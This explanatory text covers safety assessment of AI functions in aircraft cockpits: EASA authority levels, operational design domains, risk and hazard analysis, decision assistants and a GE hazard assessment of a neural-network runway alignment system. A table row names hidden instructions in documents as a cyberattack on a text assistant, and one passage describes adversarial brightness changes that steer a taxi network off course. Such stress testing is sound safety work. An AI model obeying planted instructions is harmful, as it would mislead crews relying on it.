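| Clearance support | DLR's AIR-DA | Follows the radio exchange and helps with clearances | Taxi and take-off | 1A or 1B |
| Automatic taxi | Boeing | Turns a spoken clearance into movement | Taxi | 2 or higher |
| Cross-check of the pilot | DARWIN | Looks for mistakes in the pilot's actions | Any | 1A or 1B |
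| Response to incapacitation | DARWIN | Detects that the pilot cannot fly and limits the effects | Any | Up to 3 |
| Decision support | Kairos Aeroespacial | Organises facts and compares options | Abnormal situations | 1B |
| Questions about a flight plan | Jeppesen ForeFlight | Answers questions with the pilot's own flight data | Mostly planning | 1B |

Except for the landing system's level, the levels are inferred from what each function does. The two DARWIN rows show why a project's functions are worth classifying separately. The pilot stays in charge when a tool points out the pilot's mistake, but nobody on board can overrule a tool that acts for an unconscious pilot.

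### Describing one use case

A functional use case describes one task of an AI component, including its authority, users, operating conditions and fallback. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA suggests questions regulators can ask early: which task the system supports, which decision or action it may influence, where its operating domain ends, and what it should not be used for. The answers can change the risk even for a function as modest as the radio frequency tool. The details in this example are invented.

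The task is "suggest the next frequency". A vaguer phrase such as "help with communication" could also cover interpreting clearances, where mistakes are more dangerous.

The inputs and outputs determine which mistakes are possible. A tool that looks up the aircraft's position in a chart database can fail because the chart is out of date, and a tool that transcribes the controller's voice can get a digit wrong. The output might be only a number, or it might include the station's name, which the pilot can compare with what the controller just said.

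The description must also identify the user. EASA's objectives include listing all end users with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. Two airline pilots can compare what they heard, but a private pilot flying alone in busy airspace may accept the suggestion because there is no time to look it up.

The EASA level describes how much authority the tool has. At Level 1B, the tool displays a frequency and the pilot tunes the radio. A tool that tunes the radio itself is Level 2, and its mistakes can cut the crew off from the controller before anyone has read the frequency.

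The effect of lost contact depends on the flight phase. A minute of silence is usually a nuisance in cruise, but on final approach it could cause the crew to miss an instruction to go around. The operating conditions cover the regions, airspace and radio quality for which the developers built the tool.

A list of the systems connected to the tool shows how an error could spread. If the tool and the moving map take the aircraft's position from the same navigation unit, one position error will affect both. The pilot may then check the tool's suggestion against the map and find that they agree, even though both rely on the wrong position.

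The fallback is whatever the crew uses when the tool stops or is wrong. Here it is the previous frequency, a paper or electronic chart, or a question to the controller. The fallback has to be available in the situation where the tool fails. "The pilot takes over" is a reasonable fallback for most cockpit tools, but it cannot work when DARWIN is responding to the pilot's incapacitation.

Finally, the developers list forbidden uses, concentrating on those a busy or careless user might plausibly try. For example, a pilot might ask the frequency tool for help in an emergency, although the developers never tested it for that. Forbidding this use in the manual is a weak control, so it would be better to design the tool to withdraw its suggestions when the crew selects the emergency code on the transponder.

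Werner and colleagues also recommend step-by-step scenarios that any stakeholder can follow, whatever their technical background. Some should place the system outside the conditions it was designed for, so that pilots and assessors can see what the fallback would look like.

### From operating conditions to an ODD

EASA uses "operational domain" (OD) for the operating conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of the AI component. The AI component consists of the trained model and the processing immediately before and after it. Car manufacturers, by contrast, use "ODD" for the whole vehicle.

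The two domains serve some of the purposes that requirements serve for conventional software. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest proposal, explains that EASA treats them as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers show that the system produced an output under conditions for which they had designed and tested the component, instead of tracing the output to a written rule.

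Werner and colleagues worked through both levels for PYCASX, a research version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. ACAS X warns pilots of an impending collision and advises them how to avoid it. It takes its advice from precalculated data that are hard to fit into the memory of certified aircraft computers, so PYCASX compresses these data into neural networks. Its VCAS part advises on climbing and descending, and its HCAS part advises on turning. The networks don't reproduce the original data perfectly, so researchers have proposed adding small lookup tables that restore the correct answers.

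Most of PYCASX is conventional. It gets its own position from GPS and the positions of other aircraft from their ADS-B broadcasts. A program calculates how close the aircraft will come to each other, the networks choose advice, and another program combines the advice if there are several intruders. A display and a loudspeaker pass the advice to the pilots, who must judge whether they can follow it safely before acting.

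The researchers defined the OD by dividing the operating conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic elements (here, the aircraft). Each row of their table lists a condition, its range and unit, and whether it is included in the domain or excluded. PYCASX is allowed to operate at altitudes between 10,000 and 66,000 feet and at airspeeds up to 600 knots. Adverse weather is outside the domain, and every intruder must broadcast through ADS-B. Developers assume that any condition missing from the table doesn't affect the system, and they must validate this assumption.

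The ODD for each network is not simply a copy of this table. VCAS doesn't need latitude, because the geometry of a vertical conflict is the same everywhere. It doesn't need absolute altitude either, only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. The range for that difference follows from the other limits. One aircraft may climb at 5,000 feet per minute while the other descends at the same rate, and the network deals with conflicts up to 60 seconds away:

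Δh = (5,000 + 5,000) feet per minute × 1 minute = 10,000 feet

The VCAS table therefore runs from −10,000 to 10,000 feet. The maximum distance in the HCAS table follows from the same reasoning. Two aircraft flying toward each other, each at 600 knots, close 20 nautical miles in a minute, or about 122,000 feet.

An ODD can also be wider than the OD. Developers may train a network on altitudes or speeds outside the range in which the system will operate, because the additional data can make the network more stable near the edges of that range.

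### What the DLR version added

An earlier project, MLEAP, defined an ODD for the same task using six ranges: the time until the aircraft lose separation, two angles, two speeds and a distance. Werner and colleagues count 16 attributes in their HCAS version, although the published table has 18 rows. They added the type of aircraft, the flight rules, how sharply the pilot's own aircraft can turn, how quickly the pilot reacts and how accurate the GPS position is. Their format also has columns for units, the source of each value and its distribution (how often each value occurs).

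The additions are useful because someone can check them. The MLEAP version doesn't mention the type of aircraft, so a dataset containing helicopters would still satisfy it. It also gives speeds of up to 1,200 without a unit. Werner and colleagues interpret the number as feet per minute, which would limit the aircraft to 12 knots. Feet per second is far more plausible and would give a limit of about 710 knots.

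The new rows can also reveal problems with PYCASX. HCAS requires an aircraft that can turn at least three degrees per second. At 600 knots, that requires a bank of almost 60 degrees, about twice what an airliner normally uses. An airliner could therefore be within the permitted speed range but unable to make the required turn, and an assessor could not tell this from a six-number ODD.

Some entries in the table are still unrealistic. It sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, as earlier research did, and assumes that GPS has no error. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 knots get about 10,000 feet closer during a five-second reaction time, so advice that was correct when announced over the loudspeaker may be too late by the time the pilot moves the controls.

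The table also treats each range separately, so it cannot set a minimum speed that depends on altitude. Read literally, it allows an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with an airspeed of zero. The format cannot express conditions that change over time either. Werner and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and leave them to future extensions.

Their distribution column is mostly empty too. They criticise the MLEAP version for having no distributions, but their own tables give one only where a value is constant, because the rest depend on data that developers have yet to collect. This gap is serious because test results can be a poor guide to performance in flight even when every value is within its range. This would happen if, for example, most training encounters were head-on and most encounters in service came from the side.

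### The components of risk

A use-case description tells the safety team what could be wrong and where. The team then has to judge how much it matters. Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a white paper from the US Department of Transportation and NASA, use the basic formula R = P × S: risk is probability multiplied by severity. They mention that the car industry's safety standard splits probability further, into exposure and controllability. For a cockpit function it helps to separate six components:

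- Cause is the reason for the wrong output, such as a dirty lens or a gap in the training data.
- Exposure is how often the aircraft gets into a situation where a wrong output matters.
- Severity is how bad the effect on the aircraft and its occupants would be.
- Likelihood is how often that effect occurs, usually per flight hour.
- Detectability is the chance that the crew or another system notices the error in time.
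- Time to recover is how long the crew has to act before the effect can no longer be avoided.

Suppose a camera system on a light aeroplane looks for other aircraft. The aeroplane is on a collision course with another aircraft e times per flight hour, the system misses a fraction m of these aircraft, and the pilot fails to see a fraction u of the missed ones in time. The likelihood of a dangerous miss is e × m × u per flight hour. If a collision course occurs once in 1,000 hours, the system misses one aircraft in 20, and the pilot overlooks half of those, the likelihood is 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Without the camera it would be 0.001 × 0.5, which is 20 times higher.

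But u can change once the system is on board. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, warns that over-reliance on automated systems can lead pilots to neglect their own senses. If pilots look outside less and now overlook nine out of ten of the aircraft that the camera misses, the rate rises to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. That is still much better than having no camera, but the benefit is smaller than one would expect from testing the camera alone. u also has to be estimated from cases that the camera missed, because haze hides an aircraft from both the camera and the pilot.

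Detectability and time to recover are easy to confuse. A pilot may immediately recognise a false warning of another aircraft because the sky is empty, but a missing warning gives the pilot nothing to notice. If the pilot then spots the other aircraft at the last moment, the error is obvious but there is no time to respond.

### Causes inside and outside the model

Sorting causes by whether they lie inside the model is useful because different people have to fix them. Better data and training help against causes inside the model, while those outside it call for ordinary systems engineering, crew training or security work. The examples in the table compare a traffic camera with an assistant that answers questions in text.

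| Cause | Traffic camera | Text assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inside: unrepresentative data | Few gliders in the training images | Few documents on a rare system failure |
| Inside: weak robustness, where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output | Slightly brighter light makes a detected aircraft disappear | A reworded question gets a different answer |
| Inside: out-of-distribution input | A hot-air balloon, when training included only aeroplanes | A combination of failures that no document describes |
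| Outside: sensors and data sources | Dirt on the lens | A wrong fuel quantity |
| Outside: integration | A camera that points slightly left after maintenance | A manual for another version of the aircraft |
| Outside: misuse | Use at night, although the ODD covers only daylight | An answer used instead of an approved checklist |
| Outside: cyberattack | A tampered model file | Hidden instructions in a document that the assistant reads |

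One event often belongs in two rows. Dirt on the lens is a sensor problem, but it also gives the network an image unlike any in its training data. The team should record both causes, because cleaning the lens before each flight and training the network on dirty images are separate controls, and either can fail.

### Finding the hazards

The white paper by Yu and colleagues offers a method for turning a description into a list of hazards. The team notes where the AI component operates and what it interacts with, then assigns it one of three roles. A component in a supporting role does something unrelated to the mission, such as recommending entertainment. A component in a functional role helps complete the mission without directly affecting safety, while one in a safety-critical role performs a task that directly affects the mission's safety. The team then lists the causes, hazards and possible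 harms.

For a function that detects and avoids objects, the white paper names two hazards: avoiding objects that don't exist and hitting objects that the system missed. Both apply to the traffic camera. The team should therefore treat false warnings as a hazard in their own right, because a pilot who swerves to avoid a nonexistent aircraft could lose control or fly into a real one.

The categories are less complete for other cockpit functions. Most of the examples come from road vehicles, and the harms repeatedly include "stop of service", but an aircraft in flight can't pull over like a car and has to continue to a runway. The example table has no column for flight phase, which is needed to assign a severity to a cockpit hazard. It also omits causes, although the text calls for them.

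The three roles are hard to apply to advice. An assistant that compares airports after an engine failure controls nothing, so its role could be called functional, yet the crew may base the most important decision of the flight on its answer. In such cases it would be safer to assign the role according to the worst decision the output could influence.

The white paper's list of hazards at the human interface has a similar gap. It includes an AI that misunderstands what a person wants and a badly timed handover of control, but not an AI that understands the question, gives a plausible wrong answer and is believed. Yu and colleagues discuss excessive trust in a later chapter on people, but they don't list it in the hazard table. A team that fills in only the table could overlook the main hazard of a decision assistant.

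More columns would help with these problems but wouldn't make the list complete. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that there is currently no way to be confident that hazard identification has found every hazard.

### Two contrasting cases

FOR-DEC AI is named after a decision procedure with six steps: facts, options, risks, decision, execution and check. Kairos Aeroespacial's *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, a leaflet for partners and investors, describes a tool that guides crews through these steps in abnormal and emergency situations. The table compares it with visual traffic detection. Neither developer has published a complete use-case description, so the entries marked "assumed" show what one might contain.

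| Field | Visual traffic detection | FOR-DEC AI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect other aircraft | Organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty |
| Inputs | Images from a forward camera (assumed) | Operational data, including weather, fuel and airports (assumed) |
| Outputs | A marker that shows where the other aircraft is (assumed) | A structured comparison with reasoning that the crew can trace |
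| User | Pilot of a light aircraft (assumed) | Airline crew |
| Authority | Level 1A: supports perception | Level 1B: supports a decision |
| Flight phase | Climb, cruise and descent (assumed) | Any phase in which the crew has several minutes (assumed) |
| Operating conditions | Daylight and good visibility (assumed) | Aircraft types, routes and failures covered in testing (assumed) |
| Connected systems | Camera and display (assumed) | Electronic flight bag, the crew's tablet or laptop, and airline systems |
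| Fallback | The pilot's own lookout and traffic information from controllers (assumed) | The same six steps without the tool, plus approved checklists (assumed) |
| Forbidden uses | Treating an empty display as proof of an empty sky (assumed) | Delaying or replacing memorised emergency actions (assumed) |

The traffic camera has the simpler task but much less time. Suppose its image is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. An aircraft with a ten-metre wingspan would appear about 19 pixels wide at a distance of two kilometres. If the two aircraft approach each other at a combined 200 knots, they will meet in 19 seconds. The system needs part of that time to confirm the detection, and the pilot needs more to find the other aircraft and start a turn.

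The detector's errors are at least easy to define, because each image either contains an aircraft or doesn't. Testers can count the misses and false alarms at each distance and describe the conditions in physical terms, such as brightness, visibility and the size of the other aircraft.

A decision assistant usually leaves the crew more time, but its errors are harder to define and notice. For example, it might list two airports for a diversion, with correct facts about both, but omit a third that has a longer runway and better weather. The crew can check the facts about the listed airports, but they will find the third only if they search for it themselves, which is the work the tool was supposed to save them. A complete test therefore has to include omissions and misleading rankings as well as false statements.

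Kairos Aeroespacial's leaflet gives the example of the tool guiding a captain "within seconds" when there is smoke in the cockpit. This is a poor case for the tool because the crew must immediately put on oxygen masks and carry out memorised actions, and smoke can make a screen difficult to read. A comparison of airports becomes useful a few minutes later. A good use-case description would state when that point comes and how the crew can recognise it.

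The public evidence for FOR-DEC AI is limited. AVweb reports that EASA selected it as one of ten finalists from 50 submissions to the AI Olympics, a competition at its AI Days in Cologne in September 2026. But EASA (2026) invited developers to enter by questionnaire, accepted only the first 50 entries and allowed both concepts and products. Selection therefore shows that the idea interested the agency, but it isn't a safety assessment. The company says it validated the tool in an A350 simulator, but its leaflet contains no test results. Its assurance that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" describes the tool's authority without showing how often the advice is right.

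### Assistants based on language models

Kairos Aeroespacial does not state in its leaflet what kind of model FOR-DEC AI uses. Several other assistants use a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. Such a model can answer questions about almost anything, but its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. For its 2025 AI Days, EASA (2025) scheduled a presentation of joint work with Lufthansa Group on a troubleshooting assistant that uses such a model. According to mefby, EASA's June 2026 proposal includes language models but strictly limits how critical their functions may be.

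Jeppesen ForeFlight's connector shows how hard it can be to define the component. It links a pilot's flight data to the pilot's own ChatGPT account, and the company plans to add Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Two pilots with the same app could then use different models, and a provider may update a model without any change to the app. Language models also often choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently. A use-case description has to specify the model, its version and its settings, or the component tested may differ from the one the pilot uses. Jeppesen ForeFlight's chief executive, Brad Surak, warns that general AI is confident but often wrong, and that such errors can be catastrophic in aviation.

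*Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure* compares how professional pilots, people without flying experience and a language model answered questions about six hypothetical scenarios. Some were abstract choices between risks and others were operational emergencies. The model could imitate human answers to the abstract choices, but not to emergencies in which a pilot has to consider the context and professional duties. A good score on general reasoning questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would work well as a cockpit assistant. However, the study compares preferences and judgements, and doesn't provide an error rate for a task such as choosing an airport.

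Developers need error rates for each task, because a single figure for "aviation questions" mixes trivial mistakes with dangerous ones. Even a low error rate adds up over several questions. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong runway length in one answer out of 200, and a crew asks about five runways during a diversion. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong length is 1 − 0.995⁵, or about 2.5%. A conventional database lookup would be a better source for runway lengths. The language model could then be limited to explaining how the runways compare, which would be a different use case with fewer ways to fail.

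### When the same model gets more authority

Developers can change a function's risk without changing the network's weights. If the traffic camera produces one false alarm every 20 flight hours, a fleet of 100 light aircraft that each fly 500 hours a year will have 2,500 false alarms a year.

| Authority | What happens after a detection | Effect of a false alarm | Effect of a missed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
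| Level 1A | A marker appears | The pilot looks for an aircraft that isn't there | The pilot may still see it |
| Level 1B | The system recommends a turn | The pilot may make an unnecessary turn | The pilot may still see it, but could be waiting for a recommendation |
| Level 2A | The system turns the aircraft, and the pilot can override it | The aircraft turns unless the pilot intervenes | The pilot may still see it, but has more reason to rely on the system |
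| Level 3B | The system turns the aircraft with no human involved | The aircraft turns | Nobody is looking out |

At Level 1A, the 2,500 false alarms take some of the pilots' attention. At Level 2A, they can cause 2,500 unnecessary turns. If one turn in 1,000 leads towards terrain or another aircraft, the fleet will have two or three dangerous turns a year, or one every 20,000 flight hours. The network is equally accurate at both levels, but the severity of a false alarm and the time available to correct it differ.

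Giving the system more authority can also reduce risk, because an automatic turn could start several seconds before a pilot would react, and the whole encounter lasts only 19 seconds. The designers could raise the detection threshold to avoid unnecessary turns, but the system would then miss more aircraft, just as the high threshold in SafeOPS left most go-arounds unpredicted. Tests of the marker on the display can't show whether the automatic version is safer, because that depends on how many late reactions it prevents and how many bad turns it causes.

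In its basic form, the decision assistant FOR-DEC AI compares airports, and the crew enters the chosen route. A later version could send the route directly to the flight management computer as soon as a pilot selected an option. This seemingly minor convenience would move the function towards Level 2, because the system would be carrying out part of the action. The crew would also lose a check, because pilots who enter a route themselves have another chance to notice that it leads to the wrong airport.

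An assistant's authority can also grow without new software. A tired crew that has received good advice on 50 flights may accept the top option on the next one without reading the others. The assistant is still classified as Level 1B, but its recommendation has in effect become the decision.

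## What does a hazard assessment of a cockpit AI look like?

In July 2026 the FAA published a hazard assessment of a hypothetical system that uses neural networks to steer an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. Paul, Prince and colleagues, engineers at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova, wrote the report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026). The FAA sponsored the work but does not treat it as policy. The report follows one cockpit function from its hazards to written requirements and includes test results for a real network.

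The team wanted to try out a method for arguing that a neural network is safe. It had already used the method on a DAL D function and needed a harder case, so it scored four candidates: a camera system that works out the aircraft's position, two battery monitors and the runway alignment system. Three of the scoring criteria had a weight of 9: the existence of a working AI model, the complexity of the AI and the chance of publishing the results. Safety criticality had a weight of 1 and existing verification evidence 0.

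Those weights make sense for a research project, but a manufacturer would probably choose different ones. The team also assumed DAL A from the start to make the case demanding. Normally the functional hazard assessment (FHA) determines the severity, but here the severity was partly an input.

### From three cameras to one autopilot

The chain begins with three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, which consists of an input filter and a trained neural network. The filter blocks images that are unlike the training data. From each remaining image, the network estimates two numbers:

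- The crosstrack position d is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the runway's centreline.
- The heading angle θ is the angle between the aircraft's long axis and the centreline.

The flight management system, the computer that normally handles route and navigation, receives all three pairs of numbers. It calculates a correction and sends a command to the autopilot, which steers the aircraft. Flight management systems don't land aircraft automatically today, but Paul and colleagues describe this as a possible future use.

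Paul and colleagues consider two levels of supervision: EASA Level 2, where a human can override the autopilot, and Level 3B, where no human can. A Level 3B autopilot could serve as a backup when the pilots are incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. They say a failure can be catastrophic at either level.

The design has three cameras and three networks, but only one flight management system and one autopilot, each of which would need a backup or an internal monitor to meet the FAA's rule against single failures with catastrophic effects. Paul and colleagues concentrate on the network and leave the conventional equipment to existing standards.

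### The network and its test results

The team worked with an existing network and the public images used to develop it, which Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) released as the *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset*. The images come from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They show one runway, at Grant County International Airport, from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna 208B. The camera took one image per second in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies.

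The network receives a much-reduced version of each image, produced by a method that Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) developed in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. A program crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to a greyscale image of 128 by 256 pixels and divides it into 128 squares. It replaces each square with one pixel, the average of the square's 16 brightest, which keeps the white runway markings visible. The result is an image of 8 by 16 pixels. Finally, the program shifts the brightness so that every image has the same average.

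The network has layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 units, followed by the two outputs. If the first layer holds the pixel values, it has about 2,300 parameters, far fewer than EUROCONTROL's climb-rate network. The creators kept their network small so that mathematical verification tools could handle it.

They trained one version on each of the four lighting conditions and a fifth version on all 179,327 training images. The table gives the losses on the 26,396 test images, where lower is better. Paul and colleagues base their study on the version in the last row.

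| Trained on | Tested in the morning | Tested in the afternoon | Tested in overcast | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The first four rows show how much out-of-distribution inputs can increase a network's loss. The network trained on morning images does well in overcast, but its loss is about 45 times higher at night than in the morning. The network trained on all conditions avoids most of this problem and has a lower loss at night than the network trained only on night images. But its loss at night is still four to six times as high as in the other conditions.

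The loss is a mean squared error, which combines the squared errors in position and angle for each image and averages the results over all images. Paul and colleagues give no units and don't say whether they add or average the two squared errors. If they add them, in square metres and square degrees, the typical position error is at most the square root of the loss, which is about 1.7 metres in overcast and 4 metres at night. If they average them, these limits are about 40% higher. The runway's edges are only 10 metres from its centreline.

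An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A loss of 2.7 could mean that the network is always wrong by about 1.6 metres, or that it is perfect on 36 images and wrong by ten metres on the 37th. A controller might handle the small errors well but steer off the runway after a ten-metre error, especially if several occur in a row.

The test images have the same origin as the training images, so they show how well the network handles new images of the runway it was trained on, but not how it would do at another airport, with worn paint or a wet surface. Julian and colleagues also simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, or about 10 knots, while an aircraft that has just touched down moves several times faster.

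### Six failure conditions at three levels

The team assessed hazards using the SAE method from the earlier autopilot example. It considered two ways each function can fail: the function stops, or it gives wrong results without anyone noticing. It then worked down from the whole system to the network.

| Level | Failure condition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft can no longer land safely |
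| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft can no longer land safely |
| Perception | Loss of correction data | All three channels stop delivering position and angle, so the flight management system may be unable to align the aircraft |
| Perception | Hazardously misleading correction data | The three channels together lead the flight management system to a wrong path |
| Network | Robustness failure | Ordinary noise, tilt or stretching in an image makes the network give a wrong position or angle |
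| Network | Out-of-distribution input | The images change, for example after a sensor update, so the filter blocks them and the network gives no output |

The team rates the four upper conditions as catastrophic and assigns DAL A. In the appendix, it gives the two network conditions the same rating.

The ratings are plausible for an aircraft that leaves the runway at high speed, but the assessment doesn't distinguish enough cases. Its landing phase lasts from the flare, just before touchdown, until the aircraft leaves the runway or stops, so it includes losing the steering at 100 knots and at 10, though the first is much more dangerous. Severity should also depend on whether a pilot is present. If the system stops with a clear warning at Level 2, the pilot may be able to steer by hand, whereas at Level 3B nobody can. Under its own method, the team should consider warnings and possible crew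 actions, but its tables give one severity for both levels of supervision.

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) gives a finer division. The system it describes uses a neural network to recognise which LED or other device is connected to an aircraft computer. Mistaking the colour of an LED has no safety effect. Classifying a healthy LED as broken has a minor effect, and classifying a broken one as healthy has a major effect. Treating some other device as an LED could start a fire, which is catastrophic. Wrong recognition therefore has four severities, and the designers know which mistake deserves the most work.

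The GE table omits two dangerous cases. In one, a filter lets an unsuitable image through and the network produces a number that looks normal. In the other, the network gets a clear, ordinary image wrong. Paul and colleagues discuss the second case at length and count it as a failure condition, but they don't give it a row. They also state that their list is incomplete.

### The written requirements

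The team wrote four requirements in response. In plain words, they are:

- The perception subsystem must compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's centreline during approach and landing.
- The network must compute this angle during the same phases when it receives a filtered image.
- The training data must include altered copies of images that cover all known, non-malicious variations that could affect the output in the foreseeable operating conditions.
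- The flight management system must announce a failure when the correction data from all three channels disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The requirements do not include computing lateral position. This is a serious gap, because an aircraft can be parallel to the centreline and still have one wheel in the grass. If the aircraft is eight metres left of the centreline and parallel to it, the correct angle is zero. A network that reports zero degrees therefore meets the angle requirement, even if it also reports that the aircraft is on the centreline.

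The steering also depends on position, along with heading. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a controller for the same simulated runway. It corrects the steering by 0.74 degrees for each metre of position error and by 0.44 degrees for each degree of heading error. Their safety properties applied to the aircraft as a whole, requiring that it stay on the runway and that the controller guide it towards the centre. They could guarantee the first property for most starting points on the runway, within the range of images their method covered. They couldn't guarantee it for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, because an angle that would be harmless in the middle may leave no room to turn there.

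The requirements also give no numbers for how accurate the angle must be, how often the network must deliver it or how far apart two channels must be to "disagree". Without a limit, nobody can decide whether a night-time loss of 15.7 is good enough. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a study of a similar network called TaxiNet, contains a testable requirement. An aircraft that starts up to eight metres from the centreline must come within 1.5 metres of it in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the simulation.

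The requirement on training data has a different weakness. It describes what goes into training, so developers could meet it in full and still produce a network that fails on tilted images. Paul and colleagues call the requirement notional and leave its quality outside the scope of their work.

There are also gaps between the hazards and the requirements. The filter has no requirement of its own, although one of the six failure conditions depends on what it blocks. No requirement covers what should happen when all three channels produce no output. The first two requirements also apply during the approach, but the dataset only covers an aircraft moving along the runway, so the network was never trained on images taken in the air.

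### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The requirement on the flight management system comes from the safety argument that the team wanted to test. This argument uses the Overarching Properties, an FAA initiative that began in 2016. Its aim is a small set of properties that would justify approval of any product that has them. According to Luettig and colleagues, applicants can then propose their own ways to show compliance, which is attractive for technology that doesn't fit the existing standards. There are three properties:

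- Intent means that the written requirements describe correctly and completely what people want the product to do.
- Correctness means that the product does what the requirements describe under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity means that any part of the product that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable impact.

The absence of lateral position from the requirements shows how intent, correctness and innocuity differ. People want the aircraft to stay in the middle of the runway, but the requirements cover only the angle, so intent fails. Tests could still demonstrate correctness, because the network may compute the angle very well. The position output falls under innocuity because no requirement covers it, yet the flight management system uses it to steer.

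Delseny and colleagues point out that the properties are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance. Somebody has to turn them into claims that evidence can support. Paul and colleagues do this for a component that consists of an input filter and a trained network.

The proposed evidence for intent would show that the requirements are complete and verifiable, and that the development data match the operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples. The proposed check for correctness is logically independent of development and tests the finished network on data the developers have not used. The checks take place twice, on the trained network and again after installation on the target computer.

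Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because engineers can't pick out the unneeded parts of a network as they can with unneeded code. Paul and colleagues therefore have the developers list every behaviour of the component that could contribute to an unacceptable impact and write a requirement that mitigates each one. If the list is complete and the requirements work, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm, whatever its function.

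This indirect approach places requirements on other systems. Suppose the right-wing camera takes a clear image in normal daylight, but the network places the aircraft three metres too far to the left. The filter accepts the image because nothing about it is unusual. The network can't detect the error either, because it has only the image and its training. No requirement on this component alone can ensure that the error is caught while the aircraft is moving. A downstream system must compare the result with other information, so the team added two more channels and had the flight management system compare the channels.

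To establish the network's innocuity, engineers need only show that suitable downstream requirements exist. They check separately whether the flight management system meets those requirements, using conventional standards or the same three properties. This division is sensible, but the argument is only as strong as the list of failure conditions and the downstream requirements. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list of failure conditions is complete for a real-world system.

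### When the channels agree on a wrong answer

An invented example shows what the comparison can catch. The aircraft is four metres left of the centreline. Two channels disagree if their outputs differ by more than a metre, and the flight management system follows any two that agree. The GE requirements specify neither rule.

| Nose camera | Left-wing camera | Right-wing camera | Position used for steering | Alert |
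|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m left | 4 m left | Centre | 4 m left, correct | No |
| 4 m left | Centre | Centre | Centre, wrong | No |
| Centre | Centre | Centre | Centre, wrong | No |
| 4 m left | Centre | 3 m right | None | After ten cycles |

The alert works only when all three channels give different results, so it doesn't help when all three agree on a wrong answer or when two outvote the correct one. Even when all three differ, a single cycle in which two happen to agree would restart the count.

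Agreement on a wrong answer is a realistic danger because the three channels view the same runway in the same light, and the design doesn't require them to use different networks or training data. Such a common-cause failure can remove most of the benefit of having three channels. Luettig and colleagues are stricter about the emergency lighting version of their system, where they call for redundant parts that differ from each other.

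Julian and colleagues found a weakness that could affect all channels. Their network used the same 8 by 16 pixel images but had different layers. In 400 ordinary simulations, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. The researchers then searched for small changes in pixel brightness that would push the aircraft off the taxiway, and found that changes of at most 3.5% of the brightness range were enough. Random changes of the same size never pushed the aircraft more than five metres from the centreline, so the danger comes from particular patterns rather than noise in general. The network was most vulnerable when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. Three cameras on one aircraft would see nearly the same gap at nearly the same time.

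Julian and colleagues suggested adding a second camera on the left wing. The GE design includes one, but nobody has tested it, since all the images come from the right wing. A network trained on these images would probably misjudge the position if given images from the nose or the left wing, because the centreline would appear in a different place. The developers would need to collect images for each camera or correct for its location. Otherwise, the channels might disagree even in ideal conditions.

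The ten-cycle delay is also a problem because Paul and colleagues don't define how long a cycle lasts. Suppose the aircraft rolls at 60 knots, or 31 metres per second, and heads five degrees away from the centreline. It drifts sideways at 31 × sin 5°, or 2.7 metres per second, and reaches the edge of the runway in less than four seconds. If a cycle lasts one second, like the interval between the training images, the alert comes about six seconds too late. If a cycle lasts a tenth of a second, the alert comes after the aircraft has drifted 2.7 metres, and a pilot may still be able to correct it.

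At Level 3B, nobody on board can respond to the alert, so requiring the flight management system only to announce the failure is not enough. A complete requirement would also specify what the aircraft does next. It could brake while holding its last reliable heading, or follow the radio beam of an instrument landing system if the runway has one. Either action would need its own hazard assessment, because braking on a bad heading could also take the aircraft off the runway.

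### What the GE engineers leave open

Paul and colleagues present their argument as a foundation and say that difficult questions must be resolved before anyone can rigorously validate it. They describe what developers must show but don't prescribe how. The method covers networks trained by supervised learning and might need changes for other kinds of AI. It is mainly for assuring a design before it enters service.

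They list several questions for future research. How should developers define an abnormal image precisely enough to build the filter? How can they test whether a dataset represents a complicated environment? How can a system reliably detect a network's failure during operation? Can the arguments include some explanation of how the network reaches its results? How can developers give a network a failure probability like that of a conventional sensor?

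These are large gaps for a DAL A function. The innocuity argument depends on knowing the failure conditions and detecting them in operation, and the filter depends on a definition of "abnormal" that doesn't exist yet. The assessment also stops early in the usual sequence. Its tables list the preliminary and final system safety assessments as the means of verification for the whole system, but the report contains neither assessment and gives no failure rates.

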